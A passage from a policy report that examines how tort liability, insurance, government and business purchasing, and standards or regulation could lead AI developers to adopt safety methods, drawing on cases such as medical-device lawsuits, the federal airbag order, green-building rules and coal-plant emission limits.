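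A public judgment also spreads information. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that lawsuits produce socially valuable knowledge about how to avoid accidents. After the Hooper case, any tug owner could read that a good radio was affordable and would have saved the barges. When companies settle in secret, their competitors learn much less.

### How custom can punish a better method

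Courts still rely heavily on custom as well as on Hand's rule. *Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues that this taxes innovators and subsidises companies that copy conventional technology. Suppose a standard safeguard lets through ten accidents a year, and a new one lets through five. A company with the standard safeguard can defend itself in all ten cases by showing that it followed custom. A company with the new one can't use this defence and may have to pay for all five accidents, so companies have a reason to keep the standard safeguard even though it prevents fewer accidents.

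This is a serious problem for methods that replace an accepted practice. In medicine, for example, doctors often have to choose between an old treatment and a new one. But many AI safety methods add to accepted practice. A developer that runs a new filter on top of its usual training and tests still follows the custom. The problem applies more to a developer that wants to replace a standard test with a better one.

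### What lawsuits did to medical technology

The best evidence on liability and innovation comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) studied state laws that limit how much patients can recover for pain and suffering. Using patent records from 1985 to 2005, it found that these limits reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%, mostly after five years. The drop was much larger in surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, than in dentistry, where they rarely do. Patenting of measuring and testing instruments outside medicine did not change.

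Galasso and Luo attribute the result to "defensive adoption". Doctors who fear lawsuits buy technology that makes injuries less likely, and inventors respond to the demand. When a state reduces the threat of lawsuits, both incentives weaken. Liability would affect AI similarly if it made developers buy or build better safeguards and this encouraged others to invent them. But the study counted patents, not how many doctors used each device, so it is only indirect evidence about the spread of safer technology.

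Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced many lawsuits too. Suppliers feared more lawsuits and stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

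*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents on other medical devices. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. The suppliers patented as much as before, since implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year at least, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

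An AI developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses is in a position similar to DuPont's. If courts make it pay for whatever a small medical start-up builds on its model, the cheapest response may be to stop serving medical start-ups. This would prevent some accidents, but it wouldn't spread any safety method. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw this way, because the harms are hard to predict and many customers are small companies that could go bankrupt.

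Galasso and Luo's newest study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), examines leading medical device companies. After lawsuits over a type of device, both the companies sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products of that type, but they did not patent less. The lawsuits also seem to have led to safer devices. For AI, this suggests that liability may slow releases more than research. A developer would see such a delay as a drawback, but it could give safety work time to catch up.

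### Companies that can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it might cause. Suppose the $100 million of harm in the example consists of a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster. A developer with $20 billion to lose can't pay for more than a fifth of the damage. Even if every victim wins in court, s is at most 0.2 and the developer declines the method.

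Companies respond to the limit that bankruptcy puts on liability. A small company can do the dangerous work and go bankrupt if the victims sue. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that businesses trying to escape liability for slow-acting hazards, such as toxic chemicals, had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20%. Judson Boomhower later found that when Texas made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy, small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

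Trout asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for a single company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it might depend on whether investors would give them more money. Those estimates use figures from 2025 and are already out of date, because Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public and xAI has become part of SpaceX.

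Trout had previously treated judgment-proofness as the main problem, but concluded in December 2025 that other pressures matter at least as much. Developers are racing for market share, their safety research benefits competitors, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if he had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is an appeal to intuition rather than evidence, but the adoption condition supports part of it. Having enough money to pay doesn't raise s if victims can't win their cases, and raising s may not be enough if a delay means the developer falls behind its competitors.

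### Harm that nobody can trace

A hospital hit by a cyber-attack may never learn whether the attackers used an AI model, or which one. Even if it does, the model's developer can argue that the attackers caused the harm.

Courts have sometimes let plaintiffs recover damages without proving which company harmed them. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard a case about DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market.

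This worked because the pills were all alike, but AI models differ greatly in how easily criminals can misuse them. If developers paid by market share for attacks that can't be traced to a particular model, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, so developers would gain little from better filters. They would gain more if logs let investigators connect an attack to a model, but a developer that expects to be sued has little reason to keep such logs.

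### Records that a company would rather not have

Liability can discourage the tests it is supposed to encourage. If a developer tests a model, finds a danger and releases the model anyway, the test results are strong evidence against it. If it had never run the test, it could say that it didn't know about the danger.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researchers Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field and found this problem in responses to computer break-ins. When hackers break into a company, its lawyers usually take charge of the investigation so they can keep the findings confidential in court. The lawyers often tell the investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, so the company learns less about how to prevent the next attack, and other companies may learn nothing.

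The US federal rules of evidence already address one version of this problem by barring victims from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent. Companies can therefore fix a fault without admitting guilt, but the rule doesn't protect safety tests run before the accident. A legislature could extend similar protection to those tests, though victims would lose evidence they might need. It could also require the tests, so that developers could no longer use ignorance as a defence.

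### Making developers pay for disasters in advance

A developer might never pay for a catastrophe it caused, because the damage could exceed what any company owns or leave no working court in which to sue. In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours using liability to reduce AI risk, proposed that courts treat the development of some advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability applies. He also proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that suggest a company was risking a catastrophe.

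Suppose experts estimate that a kind of failure causes 1,000 minor accidents for every disaster costing $1 trillion. A court could add $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident. Over time, the developer would pay the full expected cost of the disaster before it happened, so s would approach 1 even for a harm that nobody could pay for afterwards.

Weil's proposal depends on an estimate that nobody can make well today. It also works only for dangers that give some warning, because a model that behaves safely until one terrible failure would never trigger the extra damages. American courts usually reserve such punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm. A $1 billion penalty for an accident that did $1 million of damage would far exceed that ratio, so the proposal would need changes in the law.

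Still, the plan addresses liability's greatest weakness, that damages for a catastrophe come too late. Legislators could apply the same principle without punitive damages, for example by fining developers for near misses.

### When insurers reduce harm

Most companies buy insurance against lawsuits, which on its own weakens the effect of liability because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers can reduce it by inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, or refusing to cover those who skip a precaution. They can also pay for safety research, as American car insurers do by funding an institute that crash-tests cars.

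Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. In one American study, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount, and monitoring made those who agreed 30% safer still. Trout also cites a study of leaks from underground fuel tanks by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. After one state closed a public fund that paid for clean-ups, tank owners had to buy private insurance at prices that reflected their risk, and leaks fell by more than 20%.

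According to Trout, insurers do the most to make their customers safer when they write a few very large policies, specialise in one industry, or are owned by the companies they insure. A large policy justifies the cost of inspections, and insurers that face catastrophic losses need to understand the risks before accidents happen. Competition can weaken these efforts, because a rival can offer a lower price to a customer that another insurer has already made safer.

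Insurance can increase harm when avoiding claims is cheaper than avoiding accidents. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination lawsuits have mostly taught employers how not to get sued, according to research that Trout cites. Negligence rules encourage insurers to focus on avoiding claims more than strict liability does, because negligence gives lawyers more to argue about. Negligence rules also give an insurer that covers a whole industry a reason to keep the industry's standards low, since courts will judge each customer by those standards.

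Insurers also have more trouble with crime than with accidents. Attackers change their methods, and one company's better defences may send them to another. This limits how much insurance can do to get developers to adopt misuse filters.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff argued in August 2025 that cyber insurance is a reason to expect little from AI insurance. Insurers have sold cyber cover for decades, but they often lack good data on attacks, and past losses are a poor guide to the next year's. Many also rely on lawyers who discourage written reports after a break-in, so they lose information they need to set prices and recommend defences. AI is a newer technology, and its insurers would have even fewer past accidents to study.

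Cyber insurance has had some success in getting companies to adopt security methods. Losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment, jumped around 2020. Many insurers then began to require customers to use multi-factor authentication, in which staff need something besides a password to log in, such as a code from their phone. The method was old and cheap, but many companies had not bothered with it. Insurers seem able to spread a known security practice, but in this case they did so only after large losses had shown them which one mattered.

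AI insurers would have one advantage, because they can test a model's filters from outside, as FAR.AI did, without relying on what the developer writes down. They can't test from outside how well the model's weights are protected.

### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout's proposed law would require the few developers of the most advanced models to insure against specific catastrophes for $2 billion or more each. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would not be independent. The policies would have to cover biological weapons, critical infrastructure failures and the other disasters that insurers normally exclude.

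Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that would require thousands of companies to carry about $100 million each in coverage for all kinds of AI accidents. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to see what went wrong. Developers already have commercial reasons to prevent many of the small accidents that this insurance would cover.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to write policies much larger than $500 million. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear power companies did, and threatening to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers don't.

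The incentive would depend on how the insurer priced such a policy. A method that removed the 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster in the example would save an insurer with $2 billion at stake only $2 million a year on average. Passing on that saving would not persuade a developer to spend $30 million. But insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand, and the ones Trout spoke to suggested 6 to 10% of the amount covered for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and a discount of about a tenth would be enough for the developer in the original example to adopt the method. The insurer could also refuse to cover anyone who didn't use it.

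Insurance normally works by spreading losses over many customers whose accidents are unrelated. An insurer of AI developers would have perhaps five customers, and a flaw that affected one company's model might affect them all. An insurer owned by the developers might also be lenient with its owners. Trout replies that the developers would share the losses, so each would have a reason to police the others. Weil prefers insurance that pays only after the developer has lost all its own assets, which would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

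The proposal is narrower than Trout's employer, an AI insurance company, might want, since it would leave most AI businesses free to buy nothing.

### The law and the market in December 2026

Congress has passed no general law on who pays for harm from AI, so American victims rely mainly on state law, most of which courts developed for other products. In 2025 California passed a law that bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. That year, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal law that would let people sue over defective AI systems as they do over other defective products.

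So far, the clearest signs that lawsuits change developers' behaviour come from cases about harm to users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company announced parental controls about a week later. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing similar lawsuits, barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not have been the deciding factor. Both safeguards were simple and well known, so these cases may not show whether lawsuits would lead developers to adopt newer or more complex methods.

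The European Union has gone further with new product liability rules, which explicitly cover software and AI and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim doesn't have to prove negligence, only that a defect caused the harm. Because most of the evidence is inside the company, courts can order it to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. However, the rules mainly cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business that loses money because of an AI error can't use them.

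The most ambitious American lawsuit seeks a court order rather than damages. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair competition, which lets private plaintiffs seek an order to stop a practice or the return of money, but not compensation for harm. No court had ruled on the claims by 13 November, when Bot Mutiny published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

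Even if the non-profits win, the case won't directly raise s, because the companies would not have to pay for past harm. A ban would also apply to both careful and careless developers. The non-profits argue that nobody has a reliable way to control these systems. If they are right, adopting known safety methods would not be enough.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, as well as a Google DeepMind paper on how advanced AI could cause severe harm. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that publishing less is safer.

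Developers also risk lawsuits if they agree with each other to be more careful. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of plaintiffs accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A developer that adopts a safety method on its own does not run this risk.

Insurers have begun to limit their coverage of AI losses. In late 2025, according to Trout, insurance brokers still expected ordinary policies to pay for most AI losses seen so far, such as losses from invented facts or copyright violations. But more insurers were adding AI exclusions, and Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI that any insurer could use. Other companies sell policies specifically for AI errors. Existing policies almost always exclude war,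 radiation and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

Anthropic warned investors about this gap when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. The non-profits suing it say the company doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) describes a weaker statement, that perhaps no single insurer could cover one. Smaller losses can also exceed a developer's cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

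A developer is still liable for harm that its insurance excludes. If it can afford to pay, it bears the loss itself, which gives it more reason to take care, but if it can't, the victims may get nothing. Businesses that use AI can protect themselves by making the developer promise to cover their losses. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has made some such promises with no upper limit. These contracts raise s without a new law, but only for harm that a customer has to pay for.

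## Can government and business buyers speed adoption?

Customers can demand a safeguard before they sign a contract, whereas courts act only after an accident. Such a demand raises v, the value that a method adds to the product in the adoption condition. The method in the earlier example costs the developer $30 million a year and brings in $15 million, including $5 million of product value. Suppose a government agency will buy only from developers that use the method, and its contract would earn the developer $15 million a year in profit. Then v rises from $5 million to $20 million, which brings the total benefit to $30 million, and the developer adopts the method. If the developer sees an even chance that the agency will waive the rule, the contract has to earn twice as much to have the same effect.

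Purchasing rules avoid some of the problems with liability. The buyer pays for the precaution itself, so it doesn't matter whether the developer could afford the damages for a disaster or whether victims could trace the harm to its source.

A large order can also lead a developer to give other customers the same safeguard. Suppose the method costs $30 million a year, with $20 million going to building and tuning it and $10 million to running it for all customers. Once a government contract has paid the $20 million, extending the method to everyone costs $10 million and still brings the developer about $15 million. A guaranteed first customer also makes building something new less risky, and engineers often find cheaper ways to run a system after using it for a while.

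Purchasing rules will probably spread training methods more widely than filters. Many manufacturers save money by making one version of a product for all customers, but AI developers have less reason to do this with filters, because they can switch a filter on for one customer and off for another. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered special versions of their products to American government users. A training method changes the model itself, so a developer would have to maintain a second model to keep the method from its other customers.

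### An order for 5,000 cars with airbags

The US government tried to spread airbags by buying them. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes how the government came to place the order. Albaum was an executive at an insurer that supported airbag requirements, and had served on the board of the insurers' research institute that backed the study.

In October 1981 Raymond Peck, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to protect people automatically in a crash. He argued that nearly all manufacturers would have met the rule with automatic seat belts that people could detach. But he thought airbags would save lives, and the companies that made them were disappearing for lack of orders, so he asked car makers to offer them voluntarily. General Motors and Chrysler showed little interest. Ford, which was still paying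 for an idle pilot plant, worked out a plan with Peck. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods for federal agencies, would order 5,000 compact cars with an airbag for the driver.

GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's audit office, puts the extra cost at about $1,050 a car, or $5.25 million for the whole order. NHTSA paid this extra cost. Albaum gives $7,000 a car, which is probably the price of the whole car. In the speech *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, Transportation Secretary Dole (1985) said she hoped manufacturers would offer airbags to everyone and private companies would buy them for their own fleets.

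The order got the cars built and tested on the road. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) estimates that the federal Ford Tempos, including 1,800 beyond the first order, had covered 250 million miles. Their airbags had inflated in 126 crashes, with no known severe injuries. GAO had warned that the fleet was too small to measure how well airbags prevent injuries, but the fleet did show that the airbags worked reliably.

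Private buyers were much less interested. Ford had hoped for enough fleet orders to build 35,000 cars. It offered the airbag to the public for $830 on the 1986 Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz, but had sold only 1,453 airbags by May 1987. Ford then temporarily cut the price from $815 to $295. Helen Petrauskas, a Ford executive, thought news stories about drivers who survived bad crashes did more to overcome people's doubts than the discount or the sales campaign. Preventive measures usually lack such visible successes.

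Regulation probably did more to put airbags in ordinary cars than the order did. In July 1984 Dole announced a rule that would phase in automatic protection unless enough states required seat belt use. Ford first planned to meet it mainly with motorised belts. In March 1987 Dole's department decided that a car with a driver's airbag and an ordinary belt for the front passenger would comply until September 1993. Ford had said this concession would raise its production of driver's airbags to nearly a million a year, and General Motors had promised half a million cars with them by the 1990 model year. In 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory.

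Albaum partly credits Peck's efforts with making airbags available before the 1984 rule took effect. But the rule followed so soon that nobody can tell how many later airbags resulted from the order. Mercedes-Benz had also made them standard on all its American models by 1986, without a government order, and expected to sell about 85,000 cars that year. The airbag order suggests that a government can move a safety technology from a pilot plant into real use, but not that other customers will then pay for it.

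### City halls and private builders

Californian construction provides better evidence of private buyers following public ones. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Some required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which awards points for features such as water efficiency. The rules did not apply to private builders.

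Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of these cities with 180 others with a similar size and share of Toyota Priuses, which they used as a sign of environmental attitudes. They also compared 80 neighbouring cities with 291 similar cities that had no such neighbour. The percentages in the table are relative to the average for each sample.

| Yearly increase linked to the policy | Cities with the policy | Neighbouring cities |
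|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Building professionals accredited in LEED | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The cities registered only about 0.56 more of their own buildings a year, so the private response was nearly four times as large.

The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare the same cities before and after the policy. The increases in the cities that adopted it are no longer statistically significant, although the increases in neighbouring cities are significant. Professionals in the neighbouring cities were also gaining accreditation unusually fast before the policy began, perhaps because they had heard it was coming.

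Simcoe and Toffel think private builders followed because the policy broke a deadlock. Builders were waiting for architects and contractors to learn the standard, while architects and contractors were waiting for customers who wanted it. A city that promised to buy green buildings gave the professionals a reason to train, and private builders could then hire them. Publicity doesn't seem to explain why private builders followed, because the policy had no greater effect in cities with stronger environmental attitudes. Lower prices from established suppliers don't seem to explain it either, because they should have mattered most in small cities with little competition, and the effect was, if anything, larger in big cities.

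Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where the government is a small customer, the product brings buyers few direct benefits, or the standard is already mature. Public bodies accounted for 26% of American spending on building maintenance and repair, and green buildings earned 3 to 5% more rent. Governments probably buy a much smaller share of AI, and a misuse filter brings its buyer no comparable income. A purchasing rule could also leave AI security specialists with less time for other customers, if government contracts kept most of them busy.

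### What governments ask of AI suppliers

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House memorandum, sets rules for American agencies that buy language models. Their contracts must require models to be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must also ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report biased or untruthful answers. They may ask for more, such as what the filters block. The memorandum doesn't ban any particular model, as the law firm Crowell notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. It exempts national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless the White House extends it.

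Most of these demands would change little at the leading developers. All 16 companies in the study of White House commitments already published descriptions of what their models could do.

Since 19 October 2026, GSA has had a stricter contract clause for language models. The government may test a model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and stop using it at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A supplier must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. This requirement could discourage developers from quietly weakening a safeguard, although the supplier decides what to report and the public may never see the notice.

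GSA changed the clause after suppliers complained. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of an earlier draft. The final version drops most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and exempts AI that contractors use only internally, unless a contracting officer decides otherwise. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's note *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

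Britain and the European Union have relied more on general security rules and voluntary guidance. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections such as firewalls and software updates. A British policy note from 2024 suggests questions that departments can ask bidders about their use of AI. The EU has model contract clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, that cover areas such as risk management and human oversight, but public bodies don't have to use them. The European Commission has also proposed "sovereignty" requirements for cloud services that public bodies buy, according to the law firm Covington. They mainly concern who controls a service rather than the safety of its AI models.

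GSA's clause also includes requirements on foreign control of models. Will reports that contractors don't have to apply these to models whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. The exception doesn't cover models with only public weights. A stricter policy would bar Chinese open-weight models from all federal contract work.

Such a ban would keep some models with weak safeguards out of government work, since DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly in the Future of Life Institute's index. But it would give those companies no reason to improve, because a Chinese developer could not win back the business by adopting a better filter. It also would not affect Mistral, a French company that scored even lower. A rule based on test results would give all of them a reason to adopt better safeguards.

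### When a buyer wants fewer limits

A buyer can also use its power against a developer's safeguards. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

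In February 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The president and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company was endangering national security. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states. The label also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so Anthropic stood to lose contractors' business as well as its own contract.

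Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

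The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about depending on a product that its maker can change during a military operation. But it could have dealt with this by buying from another company, without restricting what its contractors use. The court's reasoning could also apply well beyond weapons, since developers can alter most of the safeguards on the models they run.

In the adoption condition, a limit on use that costs a developer a large contract has a negative v. Other developers can see what happened to Anthropic, and those that hope for military contracts now have less reason to set similar limits. Some customers may prefer a company that refuses certain work, but their business would have to make up for what the company loses.

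The appeals court's ruling gave one part of the US government the right to exclude a developer over the developer's limits on use. Three days later, on 28 September, GSA announced its clause telling suppliers to report any weakening of their guardrails.

### Business customers

Large companies often send a security questionnaire to a new software supplier. They ask, for example, whether the supplier encrypts stored data, which employees can see it, and how quickly the supplier would report a break-in. If each questionnaire took ten hours to answer, a supplier with 2,000 such customers would spend 20,000 hours on them. Many suppliers therefore pay an outside auditor to examine their controls, then show customers the resulting report or certificate.

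These demands probably help spread basic security practices. A developer that restricts and records employees' access to customer data can use similar controls to protect its model weights. But a bank concerned about its own data has little reason to ask whether the model would help someone attack a hospital.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much broader audits, in which independent experts would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about its safety and security, including how it makes decisions and uses models internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to confidential information and covers risks across the whole company.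 At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

Brundage and colleagues argue that weak outside scrutiny makes it harder to use AI with confidence in high-stakes work. If so, hospitals and banks should come to prefer audited models. This is still a prediction, because audits of the kind they want hardly exist. Many of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that test or audit AI. If customers paid 3% more for an audited model, using the rent premium on green buildings as a rough guide, a developer would need $500 million a year in sales to those customers to earn the missing $15 million, before paying for the audit.

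Audits also face the kind of deadlock that Simcoe and Toffel describe. Customers can't insist on audits when there are few qualified auditors, and few people will train as auditors until customers want audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Cities' green-building rules seem to have increased the number of accredited professionals, so purchasing rules might do the same for AI auditors. But AI systems, unlike finished buildings, change so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

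### What buyers leave out

Buyers mostly ask for what protects them, such as airbags for their cars or security certificates for their data. Customers therefore add most to v for methods that prevent product accidents, which developers already have some commercial reason to adopt. Governments could be an exception, because they are responsible for the public and not only their own offices. An agency could refuse to buy any model that gives strangers useful help with biological weapons, even if its own staff would never ask for such help. The American rules instead concentrate on accuracy, neutrality and government data, although GSA's right to test for safety could cover more.

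Purchasing rules also don't affect developers that don't need the buyer's money. DeepSeek is unlikely to sell to the Pentagon, and anyone can download its models without signing a contract. The White House memorandum doesn't require agencies to apply its terms to models they get under a free, open-source licence, though it tells them to check such models before use. This gap matters more for misuse than for everyday accidents, because attackers can pick the model with the weakest safeguards.

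Suppliers can also meet a requirement without making their product much safer. A builder can earn LEED points cheaply by installing bicycle racks, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed. Simcoe and Toffel warn that a sharp cut-off can even lower quality if suppliers that would have done better do only enough to pass. A developer could satisfy a request for documents by accurately describing weak safeguards. Buyers could instead demand a result, such as a minimum cost for breaking a model's safeguards, and hire testers like FAR.AI to measure it. GSA now has the right to run such tests itself, but that right will do little for safety unless agencies use it and decide what counts as failure.

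## Do standards and regulation spread safety methods?

An agency that wants to reject unsafe models has to define "unsafe". Courts, insurers and rival developers need a definition too, and a written standard can give them all the same one. A standard can do four jobs, which affect different parts of the adoption condition, v + sL ≥ c. In the earlier example, a method costs the developer $30 million a year and brings it $15 million, leaving a gap of $15 million. The table shows how each job could close that gap.

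| Job | Example | What changes | The developer adopts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a method so that others can copy it | A published design for a misuse filter | c falls | The method becomes $15 million cheaper |
| Assure each developer that rivals will bear the same cost | An agreed period of testing before release | c falls | At least $15 million of the cost was sales lost to faster rivals |
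| Define what a court or buyer may expect | A certificate that contracts can require | s or v rises | s reaches 0.25, or v reaches $20 million |
| Set a legal minimum | A law that requires the filter | A penalty joins the left side | The expected penalty reaches $15 million |

A published description can be enough to spread a safety method if most of the cost is in working out how to build it. If development accounts for $20 million of a filter's $30 million cost, and a published design with working code cuts the development cost to $5 million, the developer adopts the filter without any pressure.

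Assurance matters more if most of the cost comes from delay. Suppose $20 million of the $30 million is sales lost to faster rivals. If every rival accepts the same delay, nobody loses those sales, so the cost falls to $10 million and each developer gains a net $5 million. But a developer that secretly skips the method while the others use it saves $10 million, takes $20 million in sales from them, and loses $15 million in benefits, for a net gain of $15 million. Cheating is therefore profitable unless the others can detect it and make it cost at least that much.

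A legal minimum adds a term to the condition:

v + sL + p ≥ c

Here p is the expected penalty for not using the method, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $30 million fine is enough if that chance is one in two, and a $300 million fine is enough if it is one in twenty. The penalty also has to depend on whether the developer uses the method. If a law only requires developers to say whether they use a filter, a developer without one can avoid the fine by truthfully saying so, and p is zero.

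### Known technology at coal plants

Coal-fired power plants release nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain. Changing how the coal burns can cut these emissions by 30 to 40%. Treating the exhaust with ammonia and a catalyst costs more but cuts them by 80 to 90%. Engineers developed exhaust treatment to meet strict limits in Japan and Germany, and patents for it peaked in the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. American plants didn't start using it until the 1990s.

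*Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion* (Popp 2009) followed 996 boilers at American coal plants from 1990 to 2003. The share modified to burn coal differently rose from 16% to 67%. By 2003, only 12% had equipment to treat their exhaust, and most of those were in states with strict limits.

| States | Limits on nitrogen oxides | Boilers treating exhaust by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 in the north-east, with Washington, DC | Strict from 1999, stricter from 2003 | 33% |
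| 11 others in the east | Strict limits planned for 2003 | 13% |
| The rest | Weaker | 2.5% |

Popp used patents to measure how much engineers knew about each method. For the cheaper one, new knowledge made adoption 40 to 50% more likely each year on average, but an ordinary limit on emissions per unit of fuel made it about five times as likely. Rules had an effect even before they applied, as north-eastern plants became seven to fourteen times more likely to install exhaust treatment once they knew that strict limits were coming. Too few boilers had exhaust treatment for Popp to measure precisely how much knowledge affected its adoption.

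This is good evidence about methods that mainly protect strangers, because the equipment brings a plant no benefit except lower emissions. It transfers imperfectly to AI because, unlike emissions, the chance that a model will help with an attack can't be measured. Most of the plants also had little competition, so spending more was unlikely to lose them many customers.

AI developers may respond to upcoming rules in the same way. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in American and European law approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

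### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American power companies set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

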